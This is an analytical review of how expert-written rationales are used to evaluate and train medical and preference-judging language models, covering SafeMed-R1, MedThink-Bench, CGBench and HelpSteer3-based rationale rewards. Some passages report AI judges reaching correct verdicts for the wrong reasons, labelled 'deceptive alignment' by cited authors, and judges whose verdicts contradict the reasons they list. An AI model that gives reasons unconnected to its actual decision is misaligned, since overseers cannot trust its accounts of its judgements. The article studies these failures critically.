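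The paper's retention figures appear to conflict. Keeping 311,088 of 362,130 items means removing 14.1 percent, but the paper also reports that reviewers left 81 percent unedited, revised 16 percent and removed 3 percent. It describes these as shares of the retained items, which cannot be right because retained items were not removed. They are probably shares of the 320,710 items that the methods section gives as the size of the dataset, since 97 percent of that is about 311,088. An early stage would then have removed 41,420 items and a later one 9,622. On this reading, physicians approved about 260,000 chains of reasoning unchanged and revised about 51,000.

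The rubric scores need a similar correction:

| Criterion | Highest possible score | Items with highest score | Items with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | 2 | not reported | 0.44% |
| Reasoning structure | 1 | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Information completeness | 1 | 94.6% | 5.4% |
| Terminology | 2 | 92.1% | not reported |
| Clinical value | 2 | 96.4% | not reported |

According to the annotation standard in the paper's supplement, the highest possible score for structure and completeness is 1. About 94 percent of the items therefore got full marks on these two criteria, and only the 5 or 6 percent that scored 0 fell short. The main text describes the many scores of 1 as the main weakness of the reasoning because it treats all five criteria as running from 0 to 2.

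These scores may be high because the drafts were good or because the reviewers were inclined to accept them. Two approvals for each of 311,088 items come to about 3,900 per physician, or roughly 90 per working day if the work was evenly shared. First- and second-year residents made up 47 percent of the reviewers. In a separate test on 30 cases with medication risks, senior experts rated the finished model equal to five residents at that stage on correctness and above them on safety. Many reviewers may therefore have been little better than the model at the kind of reasoning they were checking.

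The finished model averaged 79.6 percent on medical exams, compared with 77.7 percent for the Qwen3-32B model it was built from. Ding and colleagues did not train a version on the uncorrected drafts, so they could not measure how much the physicians' work contributed.

### How a draft influences its reviewer

People who see a suggestion before they form their own view tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found anchoring among crowd workers who could see a model's suggestions while they labelled text, but did not settle whether domain experts would resist it better.

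Studies of physicians suggest that expertise helps people catch a model's errors but doesn't guarantee that they will. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians each diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70 percent of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. That group scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors affected only those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points.

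Experience also affects how much wrong suggestions mislead reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust. Reviewers in a project like SafeMed-R1 could develop the same trust without manipulation, since four out of five drafts needed no change.

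A simulation with 20 primary care physicians gives little support for the idea that editing a text demands more attention than accepting a category. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how each physician reviewed 18 machine-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 75 percent of the physicians considered the drafts safe. According to Medical Economics, all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error.

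Few edits can also mean that a draft is good. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents edited summaries of hospital stays, some written by physicians and some by a model. They made over 20 percent fewer edits to the model's summaries, which were more complete after editing. Senior physicians rated the two edited sets equal overall, but scored the model's about one point worse on a ten-point scale for invented or distorted details, most of which were minor. Starting from the model's drafts helped the residents include what mattered, but they also left some of its errors in.

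An edit history can't show whether experts left a model's judgement unchanged because they agreed with it or because it anchored their own. *ROBoto2* (2025), a system in which experts correct a model's assessments of clinical trials, records every change they make, but its developers acknowledge that they can't rule out that seeing the output influenced the experts. The same problem arises when physicians refine scoring criteria drafted by a machine.

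### What each author can contribute

The best argument for machine-written rationales is that models can produce far more of them than experts can. In Li and colleagues' work on hospital diagnosis codes, medical professionals marked the evidence in 150 documents, and Gemini 2 Flash marked it in about 122,000. The model's selections matched the professionals' fairly well, and matched them better when the prompt included a few human-marked examples. A small amount of expert work can thus improve a large amount of machine output without anyone correcting each draft.

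Cost is a weaker argument for machine-written rationales on Health Link 811, where the nurses had already recorded their reasons during the calls. The machine-written rationales also depended on human labour, because the model was given the nurse's disposition to explain. When Qwen-3 8B had to choose the disposition itself, without training on the task, its macro F1 was only 23.28. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) also found that leading models fell short of human experts on five collections from three specialized fields. Models have improved since then, but a model's fluent rationale for a label it was given is still poor evidence that it could have reached that label itself.

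Machines also write more uniformly, which may make their text easier to learn from. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) tested rationales in prompts for a non-medical classification task. Adding human-written rationales raised one model's F1 by 18 percent and lowered another's by 24 percent, while machine-written ones gave larger and more reliable gains. In the main comparison, however, software had also optimized the rest of the prompt, so authorship was not the only difference. Rationales that an expert approves may still not be useful for training. The ones that lowered accuracy in the dementia study by Su and colleagues had passed an expert's review.

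A nurse brings knowledge that is missing from the text the model sees, such as which protocol applies and what the clinic can offer that day. Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports on an analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that machine drafts often missed clinical context and could add to clinicians' editing work. Those drafts were replies to patients, not rationales, but a reviewer who doesn't know the patient would find it hard to correct a rationale that missed the same context.

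Independence matters most when the text will serve as an answer key. If a model drafts the key and an expert approves it under time pressure, any errors the expert overlooks become part of the standard, and a model that makes the same errors is scored as correct. Independence matters less for training data, at least when people supply the labels and the rationale comes after the label. A mediocre rationale may then do little harm to the model's predictions, although the model will still learn to write mediocre explanations.

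Unaided experts also make mistakes, mainly by leaving things out. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how people and models infer a speaker's characteristics from text, rechecked cases where the two had disagreed. The annotators' original labels were usually right, but for most characteristics they had missed about half of the labels that applied. To avoid anchoring while keeping the benefit of a second opinion, the project has annotators make their own judgement before they see the model's.

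Having experts write their own rationales before they read a draft gives up most of the time the draft would save. A project on the scale of SafeMed-R1 could use this order for a random sample of a few hundred questions and compare the physicians' own reasoning with the drafts their colleagues approved. It could also plant known errors in some drafts, as the patient message study did, and count how many the reviewers catch.

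## MedThink-Bench and CGBench: expert reasoning as an answer key

MedThink-Bench and CGBench are benchmarks (sets of test questions with a scoring method) that, unlike most exams, have a key for the reasoning as well as the answer. MedThink-Bench covers medical questions, and CGBench covers research papers in clinical genetics. In both, a judge compares a model's explanation with one that specialists wrote.

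Earlier collections had expert explanations but no reliable way to compare a model's text with them. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,524 difficult real cases from JAMA Clinical Challenge, a feature in the American Medical Association's journals, and 308 exam-style questions from Medbullets, a study website. They scored models' explanations with eleven automatic measures, most of which compare a text with the expert's. People with advanced degrees in medicine or healthcare rated 30 of GPT-4's explanations. All eleven measures correlated negatively with the ratings for completeness, and the best correlation with correctness was only 0.32. Thirty explanations are too few for precise estimates, but some failures were obvious, such as when a model that had merely copied parts of the question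 got the highest score on one measure.

### How MedThink-Bench scores a rationale

In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) took questions from ten public collections and removed duplicates and questions with images. Experts then chose 500 that require several steps of reasoning, in ten domains including pathology, pharmacology, prognosis and ethics. Ten medical experts wrote the reasoning for each answer as a list of separate steps. Two physicians worked on each question independently, and another settled any disagreement.

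Twelve language models answered the questions and explained their reasoning. To grade an explanation, the judge reads the question, the model's whole rationale and one expert step at a time. It decides whether the rationale supports that step:

score = expert steps that the rationale supports ÷ all expert steps

A model's overall score is its average over the 500 questions. Because the judge compares each expert step with the whole rationale, the model can present its points in any order and at any length.

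The preprint by Zhou and colleagues includes a case short enough to score by hand. A 62-year-old man has been in hospital for a week after a stroke when he develops a fever and a cough with pus. An X-ray shows a new shadow on one lung. The task is to identify the microbe most likely to be the cause. The correct answer is *Staphylococcus aureus*, but Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*.

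| Expert step | Llama's rationale | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| The blood count and the fever suggest a bacterial infection | The white cell count is slightly elevated, with mostly neutrophils, which suggests a bacterial infection | Yes |
| New fever, cough and a lung shadow a week after admission suggest hospital-acquired pneumonia | The likely microbes are those that cause hospital-acquired pneumonia | Yes |
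| In early-onset cases without a ventilator, *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause | *Streptococcus pneumoniae* can cause hospital-acquired pneumonia | No |

The score is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67, while an accuracy score would be 0. Zhou and colleagues also found the reverse, in which a model reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning.

### How much the expert steps help the judge

The main judge was GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. It graded rationales from all twelve models twice, once with the expert steps and once without. Without the steps, it had to estimate how many a question required and then count how many the rationale supported. Medical professionals graded the same rationales and gave the models average scores from 0.453 to 0.759.

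| Measure | Judge with expert steps | Judge without expert steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with experts' scores, by model | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.01 to 0.27 |
| Agreement with experts' ranking of the models (Kendall's tau) | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Lowest and highest average score for a model | 0.482 and 0.769 | 0.823 and 0.907 |

Pearson correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Twelve models make 66 pairs. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.88 means the judge and the experts agreed on 62 pairs and disagreed on 4, since (62 − 4) ÷ 66 = 0.88. A tau of 0.06 means they agreed on 35 and disagreed on 31, which is hardly better than chance.

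Without the expert steps, the judge's scores were much too high. Its lowest average score for any model was above the experts' highest. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the judge's reliance on its own knowledge and biases. The expert rationales also don't help much if the evaluation method can't interpret them well. Automatic text-similarity measures that used the rationales had correlations between −0.17 and 0.45 with the experts' scores.

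The benefit may be smaller for a stronger judge. In the test by Wang and colleagues, human critiques helped Gemini 2.5 Pro much less than GPT-4o mini.

Judges can also be too weak to use the expert steps. Zhou and colleagues had ten judges grade Llama 3.3's rationales. The larger judges gave average scores between about 0.52 and 0.55, while three small Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, gave between 0.70 and 0.89. A judge that answered "yes" to every step would give 1, so the small models probably accepted steps that the rationale didn't support. Rewording the instructions had much less effect, as GPT-4o mini gave scores between 0.538 and 0.567 across five versions.

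GPT-4o mini graded one model's 500 rationales in about 52 minutes for 80 cents. The experts needed 3,708 minutes (nearly 62 hours), or more than seven minutes per rationale. This comparison leaves out the time experts spent writing the steps, but they do that only once, so the writing time per model falls with each additional model tested.

### Whether the experts' scores were independent

The high correlations are only as informative as the expert scores behind them, and the paper describes the experts' grading in two different ways. In one passage, the experts decide for themselves which steps a question requires and count how many the model included. In another, they check whether each annotated step is present, as the judge does.

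If the experts checked the annotated steps, they and the judge worked from the same list, while the judge without the list had to guess what was on it. The correlations would then show that a judge can apply a list much as experts do, but not that the list is a good measure of reasoning. If the experts chose the steps themselves, their scores were still not fully independent, because the same ten people took part in both the annotation and the grading, according to the preprint's statement of contributions.

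A shared standard can produce similar correlations without an answer key for each case. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), physicians and a judge used the same general rubrics to score machine-written clinical notes. Their scores on one of the two datasets correlated at 0.66 to 0.86, almost the same range as in MedThink-Bench. The tasks differ, so this comparison is rough. A better test would have new physicians grade the MedThink-Bench rationales without seeing the steps.

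Correlation also doesn't measure whether two graders make the same decisions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* therefore calls the MedThink-Bench result "promising rather than settled" and recommends measures that correct for chance. It cites an audit of 21 judges in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa.

The MedThink-Bench paper reports no kappa for the judge, but kappa can be estimated from its other figures. The judge's precision averaged 0.849 and its recall 0.839 against the experts' decisions. The estimate assumes that these figures refer to single steps and that the experts considered 60 percent of the steps covered, which is near the middle of the range for the twelve models. The judge and the experts would then agree on 81 percent of steps, and kappa would be about 0.6.

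*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports a similar result with a newer judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded open answers using a reference answer, and its kappa with medical experts was 0.649.

Disagreement among physicians limits how high such figures can go. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that agreement between judges and physicians ranged from 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning, such as diagnosis and safety. Agreement among physicians was only slightly higher, at 0.57 to 0.73. The figures also depend on how researchers combine expert opinions. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83 percent of cases but with the majority in only 51 percent. The experts behind MedThink-Bench settled on one list of steps per question, so a judge can follow the list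 perfectly and still disagree with a physician who would have chosen other steps.

When judges and physicians disagree, the judges are often more lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges accepted more answers than the stricter of two independent clinicians. An overall figure can also hide criteria on which a judge does badly. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which even the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The paper recommends validating a judge on each criterion separately.

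### What a coverage score misses

The MedThink-Bench score measures recall, or how much of the expert's reasoning appears in the model's. It does not measure precision, the share of the model's own statements that are true. A rationale that contains every expert step and three false claims can still score 1, as long as the false claims don't contradict the steps.

In the pneumonia case, for example, Llama described the patient's white cell count of 8,900 per cubic millimetre as slightly elevated, although that is within the normal range for adults. The expert wrote only that the blood count and fever together suggest a bacterial infection, so Llama got full credit for that step. In the Polish study, judges similarly relied on overlap with the reference answer and often missed errors on points it didn't cover.

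A judge may credit reasoning that the model abandoned. In one MedThink-Bench case, Qwen3-32B considered a line of reasoning and later rejected it, but the judge counted it as correct. Long rationales that explore many possibilities could score higher as a result, since each possibility is another chance to match an expert step.

Evidence from other fields suggests the problem is serious. *A rubric landscape* describes ExpertLongBench, which compares long texts in nine fields with experts' checklists. Models covered more than two-thirds of the checklist items on average, yet the best model's F1 was only 33.4 percent. Coverage was only weakly related to accuracy. The review therefore recommends scoring completeness and correctness separately.

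*MedPRMBench* (2026) could supply the missing measure of correctness. It breaks medical reasoning into numbered steps, and a model has to mark each one as correct or wrong. The models tested include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all newer than the models in the MedThink-Bench study. With both measures, a rationale that covered two of three expert steps and made one false statement among five would score 0.67 for coverage and 0.80 for correctness.

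Coverage can also penalize sound reasoning that differs from the expert's. A model could answer the pneumonia question by ruling out the other four microbes, without stating which one is most common. It would lose a third of the score even if every statement were true.

The expert steps can themselves be questionable. The step about *Staphylococcus aureus* refers to early-onset pneumonia, which by the usual definition begins within four days of admission, but this patient became ill after a week. The answer may still be right, but a model that correctly called the case late-onset could lose credit for not matching the key.

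Every step also has the same weight. Llama missed the one fact that separates the correct answer from its own and still got two-thirds of the credit. Weighted criteria, which physicians have written for other benchmarks, can lower the score more for a decisive or dangerous omission.

The reasoning score depends on how much of its reasoning a model shows. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy of the twelve models, at 69.2 percent. MedGemma-27B, a much smaller medical model from Google, answered only 38.4 percent of the questions correctly but received the highest reasoning score from both the experts and the judge. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model can give partly valid reasoning and still answer wrongly, or reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

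Both explanations are plausible, but there are others. OpenAI doesn't release o3's full chain of thought, so the graders could assess only the explanation o3 gave. A model that reasons well but explains itself briefly will look worse than one that writes out all its reasoning. The researchers also extracted the final answers with fixed text patterns, which may have missed some correct answers in an unexpected format. Across the models, the average correlation between accuracy and the experts' reasoning scores was 0.44.

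Memorization appears to explain little of MedGemma's reasoning score. The researchers estimated that about a quarter of the questions were in its training data. On 200 questions that showed no sign of having been there, its accuracy fell noticeably, but its reasoning score hardly changed. The experts wrote the reasoning steps for the benchmark, so the models could not have learned them from older collections. The steps are now public, so newer models may have been trained on them.

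### CGBench: matching curators' explanations

CGBench uses explanations that expert curators at the Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a project funded by the US National Institutes of Health, wrote as part of their regular work. The curators read research papers to decide whether a genetic variant causes a disease. They assign each finding a code for the type and strength of the evidence and write an explanation. The code BS3, for example, means that well-established laboratory studies show no damage to the protein or to the way cells process the gene's RNA.

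In *CGBENCH*, Queen, Zhang and Zou (2025) collected 2,680 of these explanations. Of these, 2,155 concern the link between a gene and a disease, 286 come from a task in which the model decides whether a paper satisfies a given code, and 239 come from a task in which the model chooses the code. The researchers compared models' explanations with the curators' only for the choice of code, where they evaluated 205 examples, and only when the model had chosen correctly.

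The judge reads both explanations, without dividing the curator's into steps, and answers yes or no on whether they refer to the same evidence and reach the same conclusion about it. To reduce the effects of chance and text order, it answers 20 times, with the explanations in both orders, and the majority answer is final.

Queen and colleagues tried three prompts. The task-agnostic prompt contains only the two explanations. The task-aware prompt adds the variant, the disease, its mode of inheritance and a description of the code. The evidence-aware prompt also includes the paper.

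To choose among them, the researchers worked with a medical trainee to manually review 40 explanations by GPT-4o and Llama 4. They left out pairs they rated neutral.

| Prompt | Matching pairs the judge accepted | Non-matching pairs the judge rejected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-agnostic | 100% | 37.5% | 0.615 |
| Task-aware | 100% | 45.0% | 0.744 |
| Evidence-aware | 85% | 37.5% | 0.723 |

The task-aware prompt did best, so the researchers used it for the main results. They suggest that the full paper may distract the judge or lead it to assess whether the explanations are correct instead of whether they match. But with so few examples, the difference between 0.744 and 0.723 means little. The figures are also inconsistent. If all three prompts were tested on the same pairs, the share that matched should be the same each time, but the F1 scores imply shares of 33, 44 and 55 percent.

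The judge with the task-aware prompt then compared the models' explanations with the curators'. Some models' prompts contained no examples, and others contained 30 earlier cases with the curators' codes and explanations.

| Model | Match with curators, no examples | Match with curators, 30 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama 4 | 53.4% | 56.4% |
| o4-mini | 65.7% | 68.3% |

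Even with the correct code, then, 30 to 51 percent of the explanations did not match. These match rates are probably too high, because the judge had accepted 55 percent of the pairs that the reviewers considered different. If it made the same errors in the main test, the true match rate would follow from this equation:

observed rate = true rate + 0.55 × (1 − true rate)

For GPT-4o with 30 examples, this gives a true rate of 34 percent instead of 70. Without examples, it gives an impossible negative rate. The review of 40 explanations is too small to correct the results, but it shows that the judge is lenient. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge needs more validation.

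GPT-4o's large improvement with examples may also have little to do with better reasoning. The examples contained curators' explanations, and the researchers suggest that models may have copied the curators' style, which would make a match more likely. But GPT-4o chose codes more accurately with examples, so it may have learned something about the task too. Rewriting its earlier explanations in the curators' style, without changing their content, would help separate the two effects.

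A mismatch doesn't prove the model is wrong, either. Suppose a paper reports two experiments that both support BS3, one showing that a variant leaves an enzyme working normally and another showing that cells process the gene's RNA as usual. If the curator cites the enzyme experiment and the model cites the RNA experiment, the judge should report a mismatch, because it is instructed to treat explanations based on different experiments as different.

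Queen and colleagues say their method measures how closely explanations match human interpretation, not whether they are correct. In the abstract, they nevertheless conclude that models "often hallucinate or misinterpret results" even when the models classify the evidence correctly. To establish that, someone would have to check the mismatched explanations against the papers.

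## Rationale consistency: checking and training a judge against human reasons

MedThink-Bench and CGBench use answer keys to grade a model's explanation of its own answer. Researchers can grade a judge's critique the same way and use the grade as a reward in training. This training requires human reasons for thousands of comparisons. Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset has them because its annotators had to justify every preference they recorded.

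### Who wrote the reasons in HelpSteer3

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons. Each consists of a user's request, often with the preceding conversation, and two answers from different language models. Over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, and entry requirements varied by domain.

| Domain | Comparisons | Specialist requirement |
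|---|---|---|
| General chat | 18,638 | None |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | 4,918 | Degree in a relevant subject |

Three to five annotators judged each comparison independently. They rated how much better one answer was and justified the rating in 10 to 50 words. They also wrote 50 to 250 words on the helpfulness of each answer. The companion paper *HelpSteer3* (2025) uses these comments to train models that give feedback. Annotators were allowed to search the web but not to use language models.

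The HelpSteer3 guidelines told annotators to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the dataset is not clinical and results from it may not carry over to a physician's reasons. Nearly half of the comparisons come from general chat, where annotators needed no specialist background, so "expert" fits the code and STEM reasons better than the rest.

The annotators' ratings agree closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones). But the Nvidia team calculated this after keeping only the three most similar ratings for each comparison and removing comparisons where even those three were far apart. The figure also covers only the ratings, so the annotators may have had different reasons for them. About half of the short justifications contain words related to correctness, about half contain words related to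 clarity or relevance, and nearly a third mention length or detail.

Nvidia's own generative reward models did not learn from these texts. Their reward depended on how close their scores came to the human ratings, so a model whose scores matched could earn the full reward with any critique.

### From comments to a score

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns the comments into an answer key for checking judges' reasons. (RM-NLHF, a concurrent method from another team, compares whole critiques instead.) Their procedure has three steps.

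1. Splitting: GPT-5 reads the request, both answers and the comments of three annotators. It rewrites the comments as a list of separate points, which the researchers call atomic rationales. It keeps specific faults, merges duplicates, and drops praise, vague remarks and points on which the annotators contradict each other.
2. Judging: the judge under test lists its own reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. In tests, every judge has to give the same number of reasons, such as five.
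3. Matching: another model compares the two lists. It gives each human reason a score from 0 to 1, depending on how fully one of the judge's reasons covers it. A vague version of the point gets 0.

Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human reason, so a broad complaint can't collect credit for several specific ones. Among all the permitted pairings, the method uses the one with the highest total score. The result is called rationale consistency:

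rationale consistency = total score of the matched pairs ÷ number of human reasons

A judge's overall score is its average over all comparisons. Like the MedThink-Bench score, this is a measure of recall.

One of the paper's examples is a request for "powerful ads" for a product called Tips. The request includes the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress and a "count limit" of 100. Answer A contains four ads with hashtags, and answer B contains three shorter ones. The annotators and two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, preferred B.

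| Human reason | Matched by o3-mini | Matched by o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never mentions the name Tips | No | Yes |
| A uses hashtags, which do not suit ads | No | No |
| A exceeds 100 characters if hashtags count | No | Yes |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | No | Yes |
| Rationale consistency | 0 ÷ 4 = 0 | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |

o3-mini did mention the limit, but only to praise B for labelling its ads "Under 100 Characters". It would have praised the label even if the ads had been too long. o3 wrote that at least two of A's ads were 110 to 120 characters long, which is correct. An accuracy score treats the two judges as equal here.

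### Nineteen models, similar verdicts, different reasons

The researchers built a test set, HelpSteer3-Atomic, from 250 comparisons in each of the four domains. Each comparison has a list of three to seven human reasons, 4.4 on average. The researchers inspected 93 of these lists and found that they faithfully reflected the annotators' comments.

They then tested 19 language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Most of the models agreed with the human preference in roughly 76 to 82 percent of comparisons. Their rationale consistency varied much more, from about 0.2 to 0.4. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower. Gemini 3 Flash was also about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro, with much lower rationale consistency.

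Wang, Liu and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", by which they mean only that a judge reaches the correct verdict for the wrong reasons. In the AI safety literature they cite, the term refers to a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Their experiments don't test whether a judge has hidden goals or conceals anything, and a shallow habit such as trusting a label is enough to explain o3-mini's critique of the ads.

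The scores are stable in two respects. When the researchers replaced the matching model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, with DeepSeek-R1, the models' average scores typically changed by only 0.006. The researchers also worked with a different group of annotators to build a second test set, CW-Atomic, from 207 comparisons of creative writing. Nine models ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The main exceptions were plausible. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from third place to first on creative writing.

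However, two language models could match reasons alike and still differ from people. The paper's examples suggest that the matching isn't always even-handed. In one, a fault on the human list is that answer A fails to refute a false claim, and GPT-5 gets full credit for writing that answer B refutes it. In another, a fault on the human list is that answer B lacks a section on "Unique Abilities", but a judge gets no credit for writing that answer A includes all the required sections and naming that one.

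### Turning matches into a reward

For training, the researchers split the human reasons for all of HelpSteer3 and changed the scoring so that the order of the judge's reasons matters. They used average precision, a measure from research on search engines. At each reason that matches a human one, the method calculates the share of the judge's reasons up to that point that match. It adds up these shares and divides by the number of human reasons:

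rationale reward = sum of the shares at each match ÷ number of human reasons

final reward = rationale reward × 1 if the verdict is correct, or × 0 if it is wrong

The paper includes a trained judge's full list of reasons, which is enough to calculate an example. A user asked for a list of fighting moves for Valencia Inferno, a video game character. The annotators' comments yielded three faults in answer B: it calls the setting "streets of anger" instead of "Streets of Rage", its list formatting is inconsistent, and it has no section on unique abilities.

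| Rank | Judge's reason | On the human list? | Share of matches so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B has no section on unique abilities | Yes | 1 ÷ 1 = 1.00 |
| 2 | B writes "novelists" instead of "movelist" | No | – |
| 3 | B's formatting is inconsistent | Yes | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |
| 4 | B misspells Valencia as "Valcia" | No | – |
| 5 | B writes "streets of anger" | Yes | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 |

The rationale reward is (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.60) ÷ 3 = 0.76. Rationale consistency would be 1, because all three human reasons appear somewhere in the list. The final reward is 0.76 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

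In the metformin example, the critique that praised the warmer tone kept a positive advantage even when critiques with sound reasons received a bonus. Multiplying the rewards fixes this by giving that critique zero reward, the same as the two wrong verdicts. The sound critique then has an advantage of +1.73 and the other three have −0.58, regardless of the size of the sound critique's reward.

The reasons differ in quality even when every verdict in a group is correct, so the judge can still learn from such a group, which it cannot do under outcome supervision. It still learns nothing from groups in which every verdict is wrong.

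### Gains over outcome supervision

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models as judges, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, and changed only the reward between conditions. They tested the judges on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench tests whether a judge detects subtle errors and is unaffected by length or formatting. JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one on questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

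| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Outcome only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasons × outcome | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Outcome only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | Reasons × outcome | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The larger judge averaged 84.6 percent over the two benchmarks, the highest average in the paper's main comparison. One competitor, GRAM-R², was trained on more than a million examples and averaged 83.4 percent.

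The paper reports a gain of over 7 points on JudgeBench for both models, but its scores show gains of 9.1 points for the smaller model and 6.3 for the larger. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs in its standard set, so 6.3 points is 22 more correct verdicts. On the code questions, the larger model's improvement from 76.2 to 95.2 percent amounts to eight pairs. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, but both models improved on both benchmarks, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

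These results are the best evidence that the judges learned something useful from the human reasons, because JudgeBench's answers are right or wrong regardless of what HelpSteer3's annotators prefer. Agreement with those annotators could mean only that a judge had learned their preferences.

It is less clear that the reasons had to come from people. Part of the gain may come simply from the multiplied reward being more fine-grained than a correct-or-wrong signal. A control judge trained on machine-written checklists for the same comparisons would help separate the two effects, but the researchers did not train one. The triage study by Hasan and colleagues compared nurses' rationales with mach
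-written ones and found neither clearly better.

The researchers then used the larger judges as reward models to train a chatbot. They started from a Qwen model with basic training in following instructions and tested the results on Arena Hard v2, where a language model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a fixed competitor.

| Chatbot | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.6% | 41.1% |
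| Trained with the outcome-only judge | 19.1% | 62.0% |
| Trained with the judge rewarded for reasons | 21.2% | 69.1% |

The seven-point gain in creative writing is well outside the margins of error, but the margins for hard prompts overlap. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that writing requests often contain constraints, such as word limits or required elements, and that a judge trained on reasons is more likely to check them. The example of the ads fits this explanation. But the final score again comes from a language model judge, and the researchers did not check that judge's reasons.

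### When the reasons contradict the verdict

The researchers also tried rewarding only the reasons, and the judge's verdict then contradicted its own reasons in 7.8 percent of cases. For example, it might list serious faults in answer A and then choose A. They attribute this to the lack of a reward for correct verdicts.

That can't be the full explanation, because a weighted sum of the two rewards produced even more contradictions. The table compares the reward schemes for the larger model, with averages taken over RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

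| Reward | Average accuracy | Reasons contradict the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 80.3% | not reported |
| Reasons only | not reported | 7.8% |
| 80% reasons + 20% outcome | 85.5% | 16.5% |
| Reasons × outcome | 84.6% | 0.9% |

With the weighted sum, a judge can earn points separately for its list and its verdict, and the researchers conclude that the judge learned them as two unrelated tasks. They therefore prefer multiplication, although it lowers accuracy by about a point.

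The most accurate judge in this experiment also contradicted its own reasons most often. In one case out of six, its verdict can't have followed from the reasons it had just written. Training on human reasons can evidently improve a judge's decisions even if the judge doesn't rely on the reasons it gives.

Multiplication removes nearly all of the visible contradictions, which makes the critiques more coherent but doesn't establish that they are faithful. The judges could write up to 12,000 tokens per comparison, and a list of five reasons takes up only a small part of that. A judge may reach a verdict early and then list the reasons that annotators would probably give. The training prompt encourages this because its instruction is to predict which answer human experts would favour.

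### How outcome-only training eroded the reasons

Judges trained on verdicts alone became better at predicting human preferences, but their reasons became worse. The other reward scheme led to almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 during training, and the judges' reasons improved. The table shows rationale consistency, with DeepSeek-R1 as the matching model.

| Judge | HelpSteer3-Atomic | Creative writing |
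|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Outcome only | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Reasons × outcome | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Before training, 93.6 percent of the judge's reasons cited specific evidence, such as the location of an error. Outcome-only training cut this to 45.4 percent. Most of the other reasons were either statements like "the code has a logical error", which sound professional but don't locate the problem, or generic remarks such as "Response B is more detailed". Training on reasons raised the share with specific evidence to 98.7 percent.

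Three kinds of flaw became much more common under outcome-only training. DeepSeek-R1 assigned the labels, according to the first version of the paper, from February 2026.

| Flaw | Before training | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Praises one answer without comparing it with the other | 17.8% | 62.0% |
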